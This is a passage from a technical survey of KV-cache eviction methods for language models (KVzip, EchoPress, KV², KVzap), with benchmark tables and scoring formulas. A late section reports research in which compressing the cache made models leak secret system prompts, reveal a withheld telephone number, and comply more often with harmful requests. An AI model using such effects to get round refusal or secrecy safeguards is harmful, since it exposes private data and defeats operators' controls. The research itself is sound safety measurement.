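$$(R_\Delta q)\cdot(R_\Delta k) = q\cdot k .$$

EchoPress can therefore reuse the products from the original prefill. It leaves out the third difference because only a new forward pass could produce the conditioned hidden states.

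Lin and colleagues added these components one at a time and measured the Spearman correlation between the resulting scores and KVzip's. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers calculated it for each KV head, took the median over heads, and averaged the medians over eight LongBench texts.

| Scores calculated from | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
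|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prefill attention | 0.208 | 0.237 |
| + all keys in the chunk visible | 0.305 | 0.288 |
| + position shift | 0.678 | 0.740 |
| + imitated second copy | 0.720 | 0.768 |

Prefill attention alone is a poor guide to which entries matter for repetition, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' heatmaps. But the queries and keys behind that attention contain much of the ranking, and most of it appears once they are given the right positions. A plausible explanation is that many heads favour nearby tokens, so in prefill a token's neighbours get high weights simply because they are close. Moving the query thousands of positions away removes this advantage, and the weights then depend more on content.

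The square of the 0.72 correlation is about 0.52, so the EchoPress ranking accounts for roughly half of the variation in KVzip's ranking within a typical head. The remaining disagreement comes from the missing context conditioning and from leaving the repeat instruction out of the softmax. Lin and colleagues measured how conditioning changes the queries. The prefill and repetition queries of Qwen3-8B differed by 0.154 in the first chunk and 0.141 in later ones, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. The difference is largest in the first chunk because its tokens had the least earlier text to draw on in prefill.

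Prefill also gives poor information about how heads compare with one another. A head's EchoPress scores can be in nearly the right order but too high or too low overall, which matters because KVzip ranks entries from all heads together. EchoPress therefore repeats the first chunk exactly as KVzip would, then uses its own scores and the KVzip scores for that chunk to build a conversion table for each head. Lin and colleagues tested this step on a quarter of the RULER examples at 4,000 tokens, using Qwen3-8B with 90% of entries removed. Average accuracy was 71.0 without conversion, 77.3 with one table for all heads, and 87.6 with a separate table for each head, compared with 87.5 for KVzip.

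EchoPress matches KVzip's accuracy here even though the two methods often rank entries differently. KVzip's ranking is evidently not the only good one, and many of the entries on which they disagree must be interchangeable or irrelevant to the benchmark. EchoPress is also much faster, adding 3.9 seconds to the prefill of Qwen3-8B at 128,000 tokens, compared with 77 seconds for KVzip.

Each query and key is a fixed function of its token's hidden state, so EchoPress shows that the prefill hidden states jointly contain much of the information in the score used to find unused entries. It doesn't show how much a single hidden state contains, because it compares every query in a chunk with every key. The trained predictors that imitate KVzip read only one token's hidden state at a time.

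### Adding the size of the value

Like the early selection rules, KVzip looks only at attention weights and ignores the values. Jégou and Jeblick changed this in a variant called KVzip+. An attention layer adds its output to the hidden state of the current token. The entry for token $i$ contributes $a_{ji} W_O v_i$ to the hidden state $h_j$ of token $j$, where $a_{ji}$ is the attention weight, $v_i$ the value and $W_O$ the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. KVzip+ scores the length of this contribution relative to the length of the hidden state it joins:

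$$s_i^{+} = \max_{j}\ a_{ji}\,\frac{\lVert W_O v_i\rVert}{\lVert h_j\rVert}.$$

Suppose the hidden state has length 20. An entry with a weight of 0.10 and a projected value of length 2 scores 0.10 × 2 / 20 = 0.01. An entry with a weight of 0.04 and a projected value of length 10 scores 0.04 × 10 / 20 = 0.02. KVzip would keep the first entry over the second, and KVzip+ would do the opposite.

The new score multiplies the attention weight by the size of the value, so it undervalues attention sinks, as the previous section explained. Keeping the opening tokens in the cache avoids most of the damage, and Kim and colleagues already exempt the system prompt from eviction.

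On RULER and LongBench, KVzip+ matched or outperformed KVzip for all three models that Jégou and Jeblick tested. They then trained their predictor to estimate the logarithm of the KVzip+ score.

### Repeating only the distinctive tokens

KVzip has the model repeat the whole context, including filler. Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026) asked in *KV²* whether repeating a small selection of tokens would be enough. Their method works on chunks of about 4,000 tokens. It first scores each token with KeyDiff, a rule that takes little compute and measures how much the token's keys differ from the others in the cache, averaged over all layers and heads. The model then rereads only the highest-scoring tokens, in their original order but without the text between them. As in KVzip, the score of each cached entry in the chunk is the highest attention weight it receives from any of these tokens.

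By default, the model rereads the same share of tokens as it will keep in the cache. If 5% of the cache is kept, the model rereads about 200 tokens from each chunk. KeyDiff only selects the tokens to reread, and the attention scores alone determine which entries are evicted.

Wesch and colleagues tested the two stages on RULER at 4,000 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, removing 98% of the cache. The score was 23.2 when KeyDiff was used to choose directly what to evict, and 53.4 when it was used only to choose the tokens to reread. When the model reread the same number of randomly chosen tokens, it scored between 17 and 22, so most of the gain depends on using distinctive tokens as queries.

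KVzip+ scores at first lowered the result in this test from 53.4 to 51.6. They raised it only when Wesch and colleagues fed the scores from one pass into the next, which gave 59.7, compared with 55.9 for plain attention weights.

The best amount to reread depended on how much of the cache would remain:

| Fraction removed | Best share to reread, Llama-3.1-8B | Best share to reread, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
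| 0.98 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 75% |

These results weaken the case for full repetition when very little of the cache is kept. Full repetition scores entries that help the model copy filler as well as entries that help it copy a crucial number, and taking the maximum does not distinguish between them. If only 2% of the cache is kept, filler entries can take the place of crucial ones. At 10%, most of the entries needed for copying fit, and full or nearly full repetition works best. If the trend continues, full repetition should also be close to the best choice at 50% to 75%.

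### Copying text and answering questions

Copying a token differs from using it, so pruning the cache by repetition score can keep entries that no question will need and evict entries that some other task depends on.

The first kind of error is easiest to see where the evidence for each answer is known. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, used QASPER, a set of research papers with questions from readers, in which annotators have marked the paragraphs that support each answer. He considered 234 questions that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly with the full context, kept 25% of the tokens, and chose which paragraphs to keep before the model saw any question. The fraction of correct answers that survived was:

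| Rule for choosing paragraphs | Answers preserved |
|---|---|
| Accumulated attention, as in H2O | 0.32 |
| Random | 0.38 |
| KVzip's scores, applied to whole paragraphs | 0.49 |
| A selector trained on masking experiments | 0.55 |
| The annotators' evidence paragraphs first | 0.83 |

Allchin built the trained selector by hiding parts of other papers from the model, recording which parts changed the probability of the right answer when hidden, and training a small network to recognise such paragraphs in new papers.

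Repetition is clearly a better guide to which paragraphs matter than accumulated attention, which did worse than chance. It is still a weak guide, which is not surprising, since the model has to copy every paragraph. When Allchin let KVzip evict individual KV pairs as designed, it preserved 0.86 of the answers. This is probably because it can then thin out every paragraph, keeping the few heads and tokens that hold each one's content, without having to guess which paragraphs a question will be about. KVzip's success is therefore better evidence of how sparsely the cache stores a passage than of which passages are dispensable.

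A score based on copying also has to treat outdated information as important, because the model must repeat that too. In another of Allchin's tests, the context assigned a code to a name and later sentences changed it. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current code 96% of the time, and hiding the current record changed its answer in every case it had solved. Yet in 43% of the examples it gave more attention to an outdated record than to the current one. Keeping both records is reasonable for a cache that has to serve any question, because someone may ask for the earlier code. But a high score shows only that copying uses an entry. The answer to a given question may not depend on that entry, and, as with a high attention weight in general, the entry may still be redundant.

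The second kind of error is more serious for the claim that low-scoring entries are unused. Teacher forcing may be one cause, because the model has the correct preceding words at every position and can often predict the next word from them or from general knowledge. The entries for a predictable word may then get little attention, even though the model would need them to answer a question that lacks those preceding words.

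Kim and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a context containing a person's telephone number and asked for the number. With the full cache, the model refused to share personal contact information. After KVzip evicted 60% of the entries, the model gave the number correctly. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rule, which favours the entries needed to reconstruct the text and discards others. If so, some of the evicted entries had contributed to the refusal, even though the model did not need them to repeat the context.

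This is a single example, and deleting the same fraction of entries at random might have had the same effect. But accuracy benchmarks would not detect such a change, and a test that checked only for the telephone number would have counted it as an improvement.

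## What accuracy survives when low-scored entries are removed

KVzip's scores predict which entries a model can do without. Researchers test them by deleting the lowest-scoring entries, asking the model questions about the context, and comparing its accuracy with what it achieves using the full cache. If accuracy doesn't drop, the remaining entries were sufficient for those questions, although the model may still have read the deleted ones when they were available.

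### One reduced cache for many questions

Kim and colleagues tested KVzip on 12 datasets: SQuAD, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, a needle-in-a-haystack test and nine SCBench tasks. The contexts ranged from about 100 to 170,000 tokens. The model read each context without seeing any question, KVzip removed a fixed fraction of the cache entries once, and the model then answered from what remained. All the datasets except GSM8K and the needle test have several questions per context, and the model answered all of a context's questions from the same reduced cache.

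With Qwen2.5-7B, the amount that KVzip could remove with little loss depended on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Fraction removable with little loss |
|---|---|
| Retrieving sentences, keys or code functions | about 0.7, except in Retr.Prefix-Suffix |
| Understanding a document or solving a word problem | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Summarising, and tasks with repetitive contexts | up to 0.9 |

Retr.Prefix-Suffix, the SCBench task that failed earlier, asks the model to find a string with a given beginning and ending in a long list. The failure may have occurred because a model repeating a list finds each token from the tokens just before it, so it never has to search for a string by its ending. Repetition may therefore give low scores to the entries needed for that search.

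The early losses of H2O and SnapKV under these conditions, with only a tenth of the entries removed, were on the retrieval tasks. PyramidKV, a relative of SnapKV that gives later layers smaller budgets, lost accuracy there just as early. These methods do not always fail so soon. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* reports a LongBench comparison in which removing a tenth of the cache left SnapKV at 45.20 and PyramidKV at 45.39, against 45.35 for the full cache. SnapKV normally uses the question to score entries, which Kim and colleagues' design rules out, and fewer LongBench tasks depend on finding an exact string.

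KVzip's advantage also held for Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B. For these models, Kim and colleagues divided each dataset's score by the full-cache score and averaged the ratios, so a gain on one dataset can hide a loss on another. The fraction means something slightly different for Gemma because KVzip removed no entries from the five layers in six that attend only to a window of recent tokens. The remaining layers hold most of the cache when the context is long.

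The older LLaMA3-8B tolerated more deletion than Llama-3.1-8B, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that it uses its context more sparsely. However, they ran it at reduced numerical precision, and they cut the contexts of three tasks to about a tenth because it could not solve them at full length. A model that uses long contexts poorly has less accuracy to lose when part of the context is removed, so a large removable fraction can reflect a weak model as well as a good scoring rule.

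### From half to nine-tenths removed

Lin and colleagues give the most detailed figures, because they ran KVzip and EchoPress, their approximation of it, with the same settings and list the score for every task. They used 13 RULER tasks at 4,000 tokens, with 500 examples each, and 12 English LongBench tasks with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. As in Kim and colleagues' tests, they compressed each context before any question was known.

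| Model | Fraction removed | RULER, KVzip | RULER, EchoPress | LongBench, KVzip | LongBench, EchoPress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| | 0.5 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 48.5 | 48.2 |
| | 0.75 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| | 0.9 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 39.6 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| | 0.5 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 44.0 | 44.3 |
| | 0.75 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 45.3 | 46.1 |
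| | 0.9 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 40.4 | 42.1 |

On RULER, removing 75% of the cache lowers the score by half a point or less, and removing 90% lowers it by 5 to 8 points. In a separate run with 87.5% removed, EchoPress scored 92.1 with Qwen3-8B, which is 2.8 points below its score at 75% and 4.5 points above its score at 90%.

The losses at 0.9 vary widely by task. With Qwen3-8B and KVzip, accuracy fell from 98.9 to 78.2 on finding the most common words in a list, but stayed at 100 on following a chain of variable assignments. The word task depends on tokens throughout the input, while the assignments occupy only a few lines.

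KVzip and EchoPress also lose accuracy on different tasks despite their similar averages, so caches with the same average can have lost quite different information. On LongBench's passage-retrieval task, where the full cache scored 91.4, KVzip fell to 54.2 at 0.9 and EchoPress only to 76.5. On code completion, KVzip scored 63.1 at 0.75, close to the full cache's 64.5, while EchoPress dropped to 54.0.

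In Lin and colleagues' tests at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, the share of the cache that could be removed did not appear to grow with context length, as would be expected if long texts were mostly filler. With three-quarters of the cache removed, KVzip stayed within about a point of the full cache, or above it, in three of the four combinations of model and length, and lost 4.1 points in the fourth. With nine-tenths removed, it lost 8.6 to 19.4 points, more than either model lost at 4,000 tokens. The comparison across lengths is rough because the longer tests used only 20 examples per task and a separately generated dataset.

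### Keeping only 2% to 5%

Wesch and colleagues tested far smaller caches with KV², which has the model reread only the most distinctive tokens. The average scores on RULER at 16,000 tokens were:

| Fraction removed | Llama-3.1-8B, KVzip | Llama-3.1-8B, KV² | Qwen3-8B, KVzip | Qwen3-8B, KV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| 0.75 | 92.6 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| 0.9 | 82.4 | 75.7 | 78.3 | 76.2 |
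| 0.95 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| 0.98 | 18.8 | 64.4 | 18.9 | 62.2 |

KVzip does better when at least a tenth of the cache remains, but KV² does much better with less than that. KV² also does better on LongBench when the cache is very small. With 95% of Qwen3-8B's cache removed, KV² scored 38.3 and KVzip 22.6, compared with 47.2 for the full cache. With 98% removed, KV² scored 33.0 and KVzip 16.1.

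Qwen3-8B averaged 62.2 with 98% of cache entries removed, but almost no individual task scored close to that average. The model still found a single hidden needle every time and scored 97.8 on variable tracking. On two tasks that hide the needle among many similar ones, it scored 0, compared with 99.6 or more with the full cache. On the two question-answering tasks, its scores fell from 75.6 to 23.6 and from 58.0 to 27.2.

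Wesch and colleagues also used InfiniteBench, a benchmark with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. After compression, the models could still find a passkey hidden in filler, but they mostly failed to look up values in a long list of key-value pairs. No method scored above 8 on this lookup task, even with 10% of the cache left, while the full cache scored between 60 and 64. A very small cache can hold a few facts that stand out, but it must keep nearly all the items when a question may concern any one of thousands that are equally distinctive.

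The contexts in these tests included the task instructions and, for some tasks, worked examples, so the eviction methods had some information about the kind of question that would follow, but not the question itself.

### Cases where deletion raises accuracy

Some scores improve when entries are removed. Kim and colleagues saw this on a few tasks with repetitive contexts, and in Lin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B's LongBench average rises from 47.5 to 49.8 when KVzip removes three-quarters of the cache. Nearly all of that rise comes from one subset, TREC, in which the model reads a long series of questions labelled by type and then labels a new one. The following table shows KVzip's TREC scores and the LongBench averages with and without TREC. The averages without TREC are recalculated from the scores for the other 11 tasks.

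| | Full cache | 0.5 removed | 0.75 removed | 0.9 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TREC | 41.0 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, all 12 tasks | 47.5 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, without TREC | 48.1 | 48.2 | 47.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TREC | 29.5 | 16.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all 12 tasks | 46.5 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without TREC | 48.0 | 46.5 | 45.2 | 39.9 |

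Without TREC, Qwen3-8B's accuracy changes little up to 0.75. Llama-3.1-8B loses accuracy at every step, and its loss at 0.75 is 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 when TREC is included.

Kim and colleagues suggest that eviction reduces distraction, since deleting irrelevant entries leaves more attention for the relevant ones. Jégou and Jeblick instead point to over-prompting, an effect other researchers have reported in which adding examples to a prompt lowers accuracy. Deleting entries would then help in the same way as shortening the prompt.

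Wesch and colleagues' results on a version of LongBench with more evenly distributed lengths fit the second explanation, over-prompting. With the full cache, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TREC was 30 on the shortest inputs, 22 on longer ones and 14 on the longest. After KV² removed 95% of the cache, it scored 30.5, 54 and 40, so deletion helped only where there were many examples. But longer inputs also contain more potential distractions, which in TREC are the examples themselves. A better test would remove examples from the prompt and leave the cache alone. If over-prompting explains the gain, the shorter prompt should reproduce it.

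Removing entries may not improve Llama's accuracy at all. With the full cache, Lin and colleagues report a TREC score of 29.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, while Wesch and colleagues report 73.0 on the standard LongBench version and *DropKV* (2026), which presents another eviction method, reports 73.5. After KVzip removed nine-tenths of the cache, Lin and colleagues measured 45.5 and Wesch and colleagues 44.5, so the first group found a gain of 16 points and the second a loss of 28.5. Differences in prompt format or answer extraction could cause this discrepancy. On Qwen3-8B, the same deletion raised the score from 41.0 to 57.0 for Lin and colleagues and from 40.5 to 56.0 for Wesch and colleagues, so that gain is probably real.

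A real gain in accuracy after entries are deleted is evidence that the model was using them, since deleting entries that no query read would have changed nothing. The deleted TREC entries appear to have made the answers worse, so they could be removed even though they were neither unread nor redundant.

### How the benchmarks affect the result

Filler text can greatly inflate the fraction of the cache that can be removed. In RULER's simplest needle task, Qwen3-8B still had perfect accuracy after KVzip removed 99.5% of a 16,000-token cache.

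Jégou and Jeblick trained a network to imitate KVzip's scores and removed every entry it scored below a fixed threshold, so the fraction removed depends on the text. At the same threshold, this removed 0.74 of the cache on RULER at 4,000 tokens and 0.66 on LongBench with Qwen3-8B. The fractions were 0.68 and 0.62 with Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.68 and 0.57 with Qwen3-32B. Jégou and Jeblick attribute this difference of 0.06 to 0.11 to RULER's synthetic, repetitive text, since LongBench consists mostly of real documents.

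LongBench has more realistic texts but typically only 200 examples per subset. If a model answers half of them correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 200} \approx 0.035$, or 3.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points to either side. Comparing two caches on the same questions reduces the noise, but a difference of two or three points on one subset still means little. Qwen's rise of 31.5 points on TREC is too large to be noise, but it alone adds 2.6 points to a 12-task average, so papers that report only the average can mislead. Jégou and Jeblick found this problem with Expected Attention, a method that estimates which entries future queries will attend to. It seemed to outperform the full cache on LongBench, largely because of TREC, but it lost accuracy on several other subsets.

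Another weakness of question-answering tasks is that a model can answer some of the questions without the context. On one of the RULER question-answering tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 75.6 with the full cache and 24.4 after KVzip had removed 99.5% of the entries. Two other methods scored 22.0 and 26.8 with the same share removed. About a quarter of the answers thus seem to come from the model's own knowledge or from guessing, and removing entries can't affect them. With 90% of the entries removed, KVzip scored 59.8, a loss of about 21% of the full-cache accuracy and about 31% of the 51 points that depend on the context.

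### Changed answers behind stable accuracy

Removing entries can change which questions a model answers correctly without changing its accuracy, if it gains as many correct answers as it loses. Shamil and Arefeen (2026), in *Generic, Not Wrong*, measured how often this happens with LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos. They kept all the text entries and between half and one-sixteenth of the video frame entries, chosen by the attention they received from all input tokens, by the attention they received from text tokens only, or at random.

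In all 12 combinations of rule and cache size, accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions stayed within 2.5 points of the full cache's 51.5%, but between 12% and 27% of the answers changed. For example, when the rule based on text tokens kept a quarter of the frame entries, 175 answers changed. Of these, 70 went from wrong to right, 46 from right to wrong, and 59 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy rose by 2.4 points.

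Accuracy also did not separate the attention-based rules from random selection, which was never the worst of the three. A more sensitive measure did separate them when half the entries remained. Shamil and Arefeen had the full-cache model describe each video, fed the same text to the model with the reduced cache, and counted how often its most likely next token differed. It differed 3.6% of the time with the rule based on text tokens, 5.0% with random selection and 5.8% with the rule based on all tokens. With one-sixteenth of the entries left, all three were near 12%.

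Removing low-scored entries made the model's video captions less specific. Shamil and Arefeen tested whether each caption could be matched to its own video by comparing it with human captions of 998 videos. The right video ranked first 33.0% of the time with the full cache, but only 15.4% with a sixteenth of the frame entries, chosen by attention from all tokens. The reduced cache also made captions shorter, but cutting the full-cache captions to the same length lowered the figure only to about 30%. The reduced-cache captions did not contain more errors, but they used more general words and left out details that distinguished one video from another. A standard measure of caption quality still rose, because the shorter captions were closer in length to the human ones.

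Shamil and Arefeen did not test KVzip, and entries for video frames may be more interchangeable than entries for text. But with any method, accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. KVzip's flat curves show that the model answers about as many questions correctly with the reduced cache. Finding out how often its behaviour has changed would require comparing individual answers.

### Instructions and refusals

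Benchmarks with one question per document cannot show whether a model has stopped following a second instruction. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested for this failure in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, using Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They took 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a certain language. They put each instruction in a system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation, along with a second instruction to keep the system prompt secret. They then compressed only the system prompt and gave the model either an ordinary task or a request to repeat its instructions. The ordinary task showed whether the model still followed the IFEval instruction, and the request to repeat showed how much of the secret text reappeared in the answer.

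The comparison covered five eviction rules: StreamingLLM, SnapKV, H2O, TOVA and K-Norm. TOVA keeps the entries the last token attends to most, and K-Norm selects entries by the length of their keys. When the secrecy instruction came first, the models generally kept following the IFEval instruction even when a high fraction of entries was removed, so a test of that instruction alone would have shown almost no harm. But they began to reveal the system prompt. This leakage rose with the fraction removed and fell again only at the highest fractions, where the model had lost too much of the text to repeat it.

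The order of the instructions made a large difference. When the secrecy instruction came last, the models quickly got worse at following the IFEval instruction. In both orders, how much of each instruction the rules removed helps explain the result. StreamingLLM keeps the most recent tokens, so it mostly deletes whichever instruction comes first. SnapKV and H2O also favoured the later instruction, while TOVA tended to keep the secrecy instruction in either position.

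Chen and colleagues then changed which entries the rules kept without changing how many. One variant protected a single phrase of the secrecy instruction, which told the model not to disclose the text and what to reply instead, and another removed the same fraction from each instruction. They scored each variant by averaging its gain in instruction-following accuracy and its reduction in leakage over fractions from 0.4 to 0.7. Both measures were on a scale from 0 to 1.

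| Rule | Phrase protected, Llama3 | Phrase protected, Qwen2.5 | Equal fractions, Llama3 | Equal fractions, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | +0.196 | +0.169 | +0.220 | +0.183 |
| SnapKV | +0.051 | +0.124 | +0.047 | +0.048 |
| TOVA | +0.028 | +0.070 | +0.025 | +0.016 |
| H2O | +0.020 | +0.114 | +0.006 | +0.020 |
| K-Norm | +0.001 | +0.082 | +0.024 | +0.014 |

Every change is positive, though several are smaller than their margins of error. The gains from protecting one phrase are more informative because they show that the original rules had deleted entries the model needed to keep the secret and kept others it needed less. The effect of deletion was hard to measure in some settings, such as prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words built from TREC examples, where the models leaked the text even with the full cache.

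Chen and colleagues did not test KVzip, and Kim and colleagues exempt the system prompt from eviction, which would avoid this failure. A secrecy or privacy rule elsewhere in the context would not be protected. KVzip may be especially prone to such leaks, because the leakage test's request to repeat all previous instructions is almost the same as the prompt KVzip uses for scoring. Llama-3.1-8B withheld a telephone number with the full cache but gave it out after eviction. This would fit that explanation, but it is a single example.

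*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) provides more systematic evidence on refusals, from another compression method. Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests more often when FastKV compressed its input, and this result held over ten random seeds and two kinds of test. FastKV passes only some of the tokens to the model's later layers while the model reads the prompt, so the model may have lost the information that would have led it to refuse during prefill, before it used the reduced cache to answer. Evidence of this kind is still scarce. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) lists six eviction methods among the cache-compression work that optimises for speed or text prediction without measuring whether the effects of safety training survive.

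## Predicting the scores from hidden states

KVzip identifies important entries by running the context through the model a second time, and EchoPress replaces most of that run with arithmetic on a whole chunk of queries and keys. In 2026, two groups tried using only the hidden state of one token at one layer. They trained small networks to turn that vector into a score for each KV head, then evicted the entries with low scores.

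Deleting 70% of a cache without harm shows that the deleted entries were dispensable, but successfully predicting the scores from hidden states would also show that such entries can be identified early. Because of the attention mask, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the text before it, not on the rest of the document or a later question about it. A network that receives only this state can predict an entry's later use only if that use is already largely settled when the model reads the token. *Fast KVzip* (Kim, Han and Yun, 2026) claims that it is, calling the future use of KV pairs "largely an intrinsic property".

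The claim has limits, because answering two questions about the same SQuAD passage used largely different entries, and a single score per entry can't be right for both. A predictor can at best estimate how useful an entry is on average or in a proxy task. Both groups chose repetition as the proxy task.

### From a hidden state to a decision

Jégou and Jeblick's method, KVzap, attaches a small network to each layer of the model. They trained a linear version, which multiplies the hidden state by a single matrix, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer an eighth as wide as the hidden state. For each KV head, both versions estimate the logarithm of the entry's KVzip+ score, which is calculated by multiplying the attention weight by the relative size of the value.

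The training text came from a sample of NVIDIA's pretraining data that mixes English, other languages, code and mathematics. Jégou and Jeblick kept prompts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, computed the KVzip+ scores for about 2,400 of them, and drew 500 random tokens from each. This gave 1.2 million pairs of hidden state and score for each KV head. They held out another 23,000 tokens for validation, which at 500 per prompt is only about 45 prompts.

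Here is what happens to one token of a prompt to Qwen3-8B, at one of the model's 36 layers.

1. The layer receives the token's hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. A first matrix reduces it to 512 numbers, and a nonlinear function (GELU) reshapes each of them.
3. A second matrix turns the 512 numbers into eight scores, one for each KV head.
4. KVzap compares each score with a fixed threshold, here −4, and marks the entries below it for eviction.
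5. The eviction takes effect once the token is no longer among the 128 most recent.

Suppose the threshold is −4 and the eight scores are −1.5, −2.9, −3.7, −4.4, −5.0, −5.8, −6.3 and −7.1. The first three heads keep their entries for this token and the other five lose theirs. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but the natural logarithm is much more likely, since Jégou and Jeblick chose log scores to match the exponential in the softmax. The threshold then corresponds to a KVzip+ score of $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$, so an entry exactly at the threshold would have contributed, at its peak during the repetition, a vector 1.8% as long as the hidden state it was added to. In base 10 the cutoff would be 0.0001, and the thresholds of −9 to −6 for Llama-3.1-8B would lie between a billionth and a millionth, which seems implausibly low.

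The 36 layers require 288 such decisions per token. KVzap removed 74% of the cache on RULER, so an average token kept about 75 of its 288 entries. The two matrices and their offsets hold 2.1 million parameters per layer, or 75.7 million in all, the number Jégou and Jeblick list on the predictor's model card. That is just under 1% of the language model's size.

### How well the predictions fit

Jégou and Jeblick measured the fit by the squared correlation ($R^2$) between predicted and actual log scores. They calculated it separately for each KV head and averaged over all heads.

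| Model | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.671 | 0.711 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.743 | 0.772 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.629 | 0.668 |

The correlations are computed within each head, so they measure how well the network tells a head's tokens apart. Learning only that some heads have higher scores than others would not improve them. The linear version comes within 0.03 to 0.04 of the MLP, so a simple weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers captures most of what the larger network can extract.

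Both versions did worst in the first layer. The hidden state there is just the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Jégou and Jeblick take the weak fit as a sign that a token's identity is not enough to infer its score. In later layers, the hidden state also contains information from earlier text, and the prediction improves.

They also tried to predict the scores from the keys and values, and the fit was worse. The model computes both from the hidden state, so they can't contain anything about the token that the hidden state lacks. The worse fit means that some of the evidence about whether later tokens will read an entry is in directions of the hidden state that the key and value matrices discard, and so is missing from the entry.

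The predictor fails at short range. On LongBench's code-completion task, Qwen3-8B with the MLP and a threshold of −4 scored 62.5% when KVzap always kept the 128 most recent tokens, and 28.4% when it did not. A window of 512 tokens gave 62.4%. Jégou and Jeblick attribute the drop without a window to the lack of explicit position information in hidden states. The training target probably contributes too. During repetition, the queries come from a copy placed after the whole original, so the scores largely leave out how much the tokens immediately after a given token attend to it. Even a perfect prediction of the target would then undervalue recent entries, and the window compensates for this.

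### Accuracy with KVzap

Jégou and Jeblick report the best combination of network and threshold for each of the three models. Each cell gives the score with the full cache, the score after eviction, and the fraction removed.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B (MLP, −4) | Llama-3.1-8B (linear, −7) | Qwen3-32B (MLP, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.3, 95.1 (0.74) | 95.7, 95.6 (0.68) | 95.7, 96.0 (0.68) |
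| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 93.0, 92.8 (0.72) | 93.4, 93.3 (0.70) | 95.2, 95.0 (0.65) |
| LongBench | 46.7, 46.5 (0.66) | 45.3, 44.7 (0.62) | 50.6, 50.4 (0.57) |
| AIME 2025, pass@4 | 0.77, 0.77 (0.75) | not tested | 0.83, 0.87 (0.60) |

KVzap's configurations were chosen after the results were known, so the table is a little flattering, but the losses on RULER and LongBench are so small that this hardly matters. They are also about the same as KVzip's. With Qwen3-8B on RULER, KVzip scored 95.1 with three-quarters of the cache removed, and KVzap reaches about the same score without the second pass.

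The AIME row reports pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so a model that used to solve a problem every time and now solves it once in four shows no decline. Jégou and Jeblick also list the number of correct answers in each attempt. For Qwen3-8B, the full cache gave 18, 20, 21 and 21 out of 30, and KVzap at −4 gave 16, 17, 19 and 20. The mean falls from 20 to 18. Based on the variation between attempts, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 problems, and chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in seven.

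So the decline is within the noise, though the other thresholds make it look less like an accident. These are the mean numbers of correct answers per attempt, recalculated from the same list:

| Threshold | Qwen3-8B, linear | Qwen3-8B, MLP | Qwen3-32B, linear | Qwen3-32B, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| −6 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| −5 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 21.5 |
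| −4 | 12.8 | 18.0 | 11.5 | 21.0 |
| −3 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 16.8 |

With the MLP, Qwen3-8B matches the full cache at thresholds up to −5 but loses half its correct answers at −3, so there is probably a small real loss at −4. Qwen3-32B shows no sign of harm at −4, but the MLP removed only 60% of its cache there.

The linear predictor can fail abruptly. At a threshold of −3, it removed 96% of Qwen3-8B's cache and the model solved nothing. A predictor fitted by least squares produces scores that are less spread out than the real ones, and the weaker the fit, the more they bunch around the average. When the threshold is above that average, a weaker predictor puts more entries below it. The same threshold therefore removes more entries with the linear version, so comparing the two versions at equal thresholds mixes up the quality of the ranking with the amount removed.

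### Fast KVzip

Kim, Han and Yun developed their predictor at the same time and from the same basic idea, but made different choices at almost every step. Jang-Hyun Kim, the first author, also led the work on KVzip.

Their network imitates attention. From the hidden state $h$ it computes, for each KV head, one short key $k$ and one short query $q_j$ for each of the $G$ query heads that share it, all with 16 numbers. The score compares the token's query with the token's own key, in competition with 16 learned vectors per layer, the sink keys:

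$$s = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k)}{\exp(q_j\cdot k)+\sum_{r=1}^{16}\exp(q_j\cdot k^{\text{sink}}_r)+b_j}.$$

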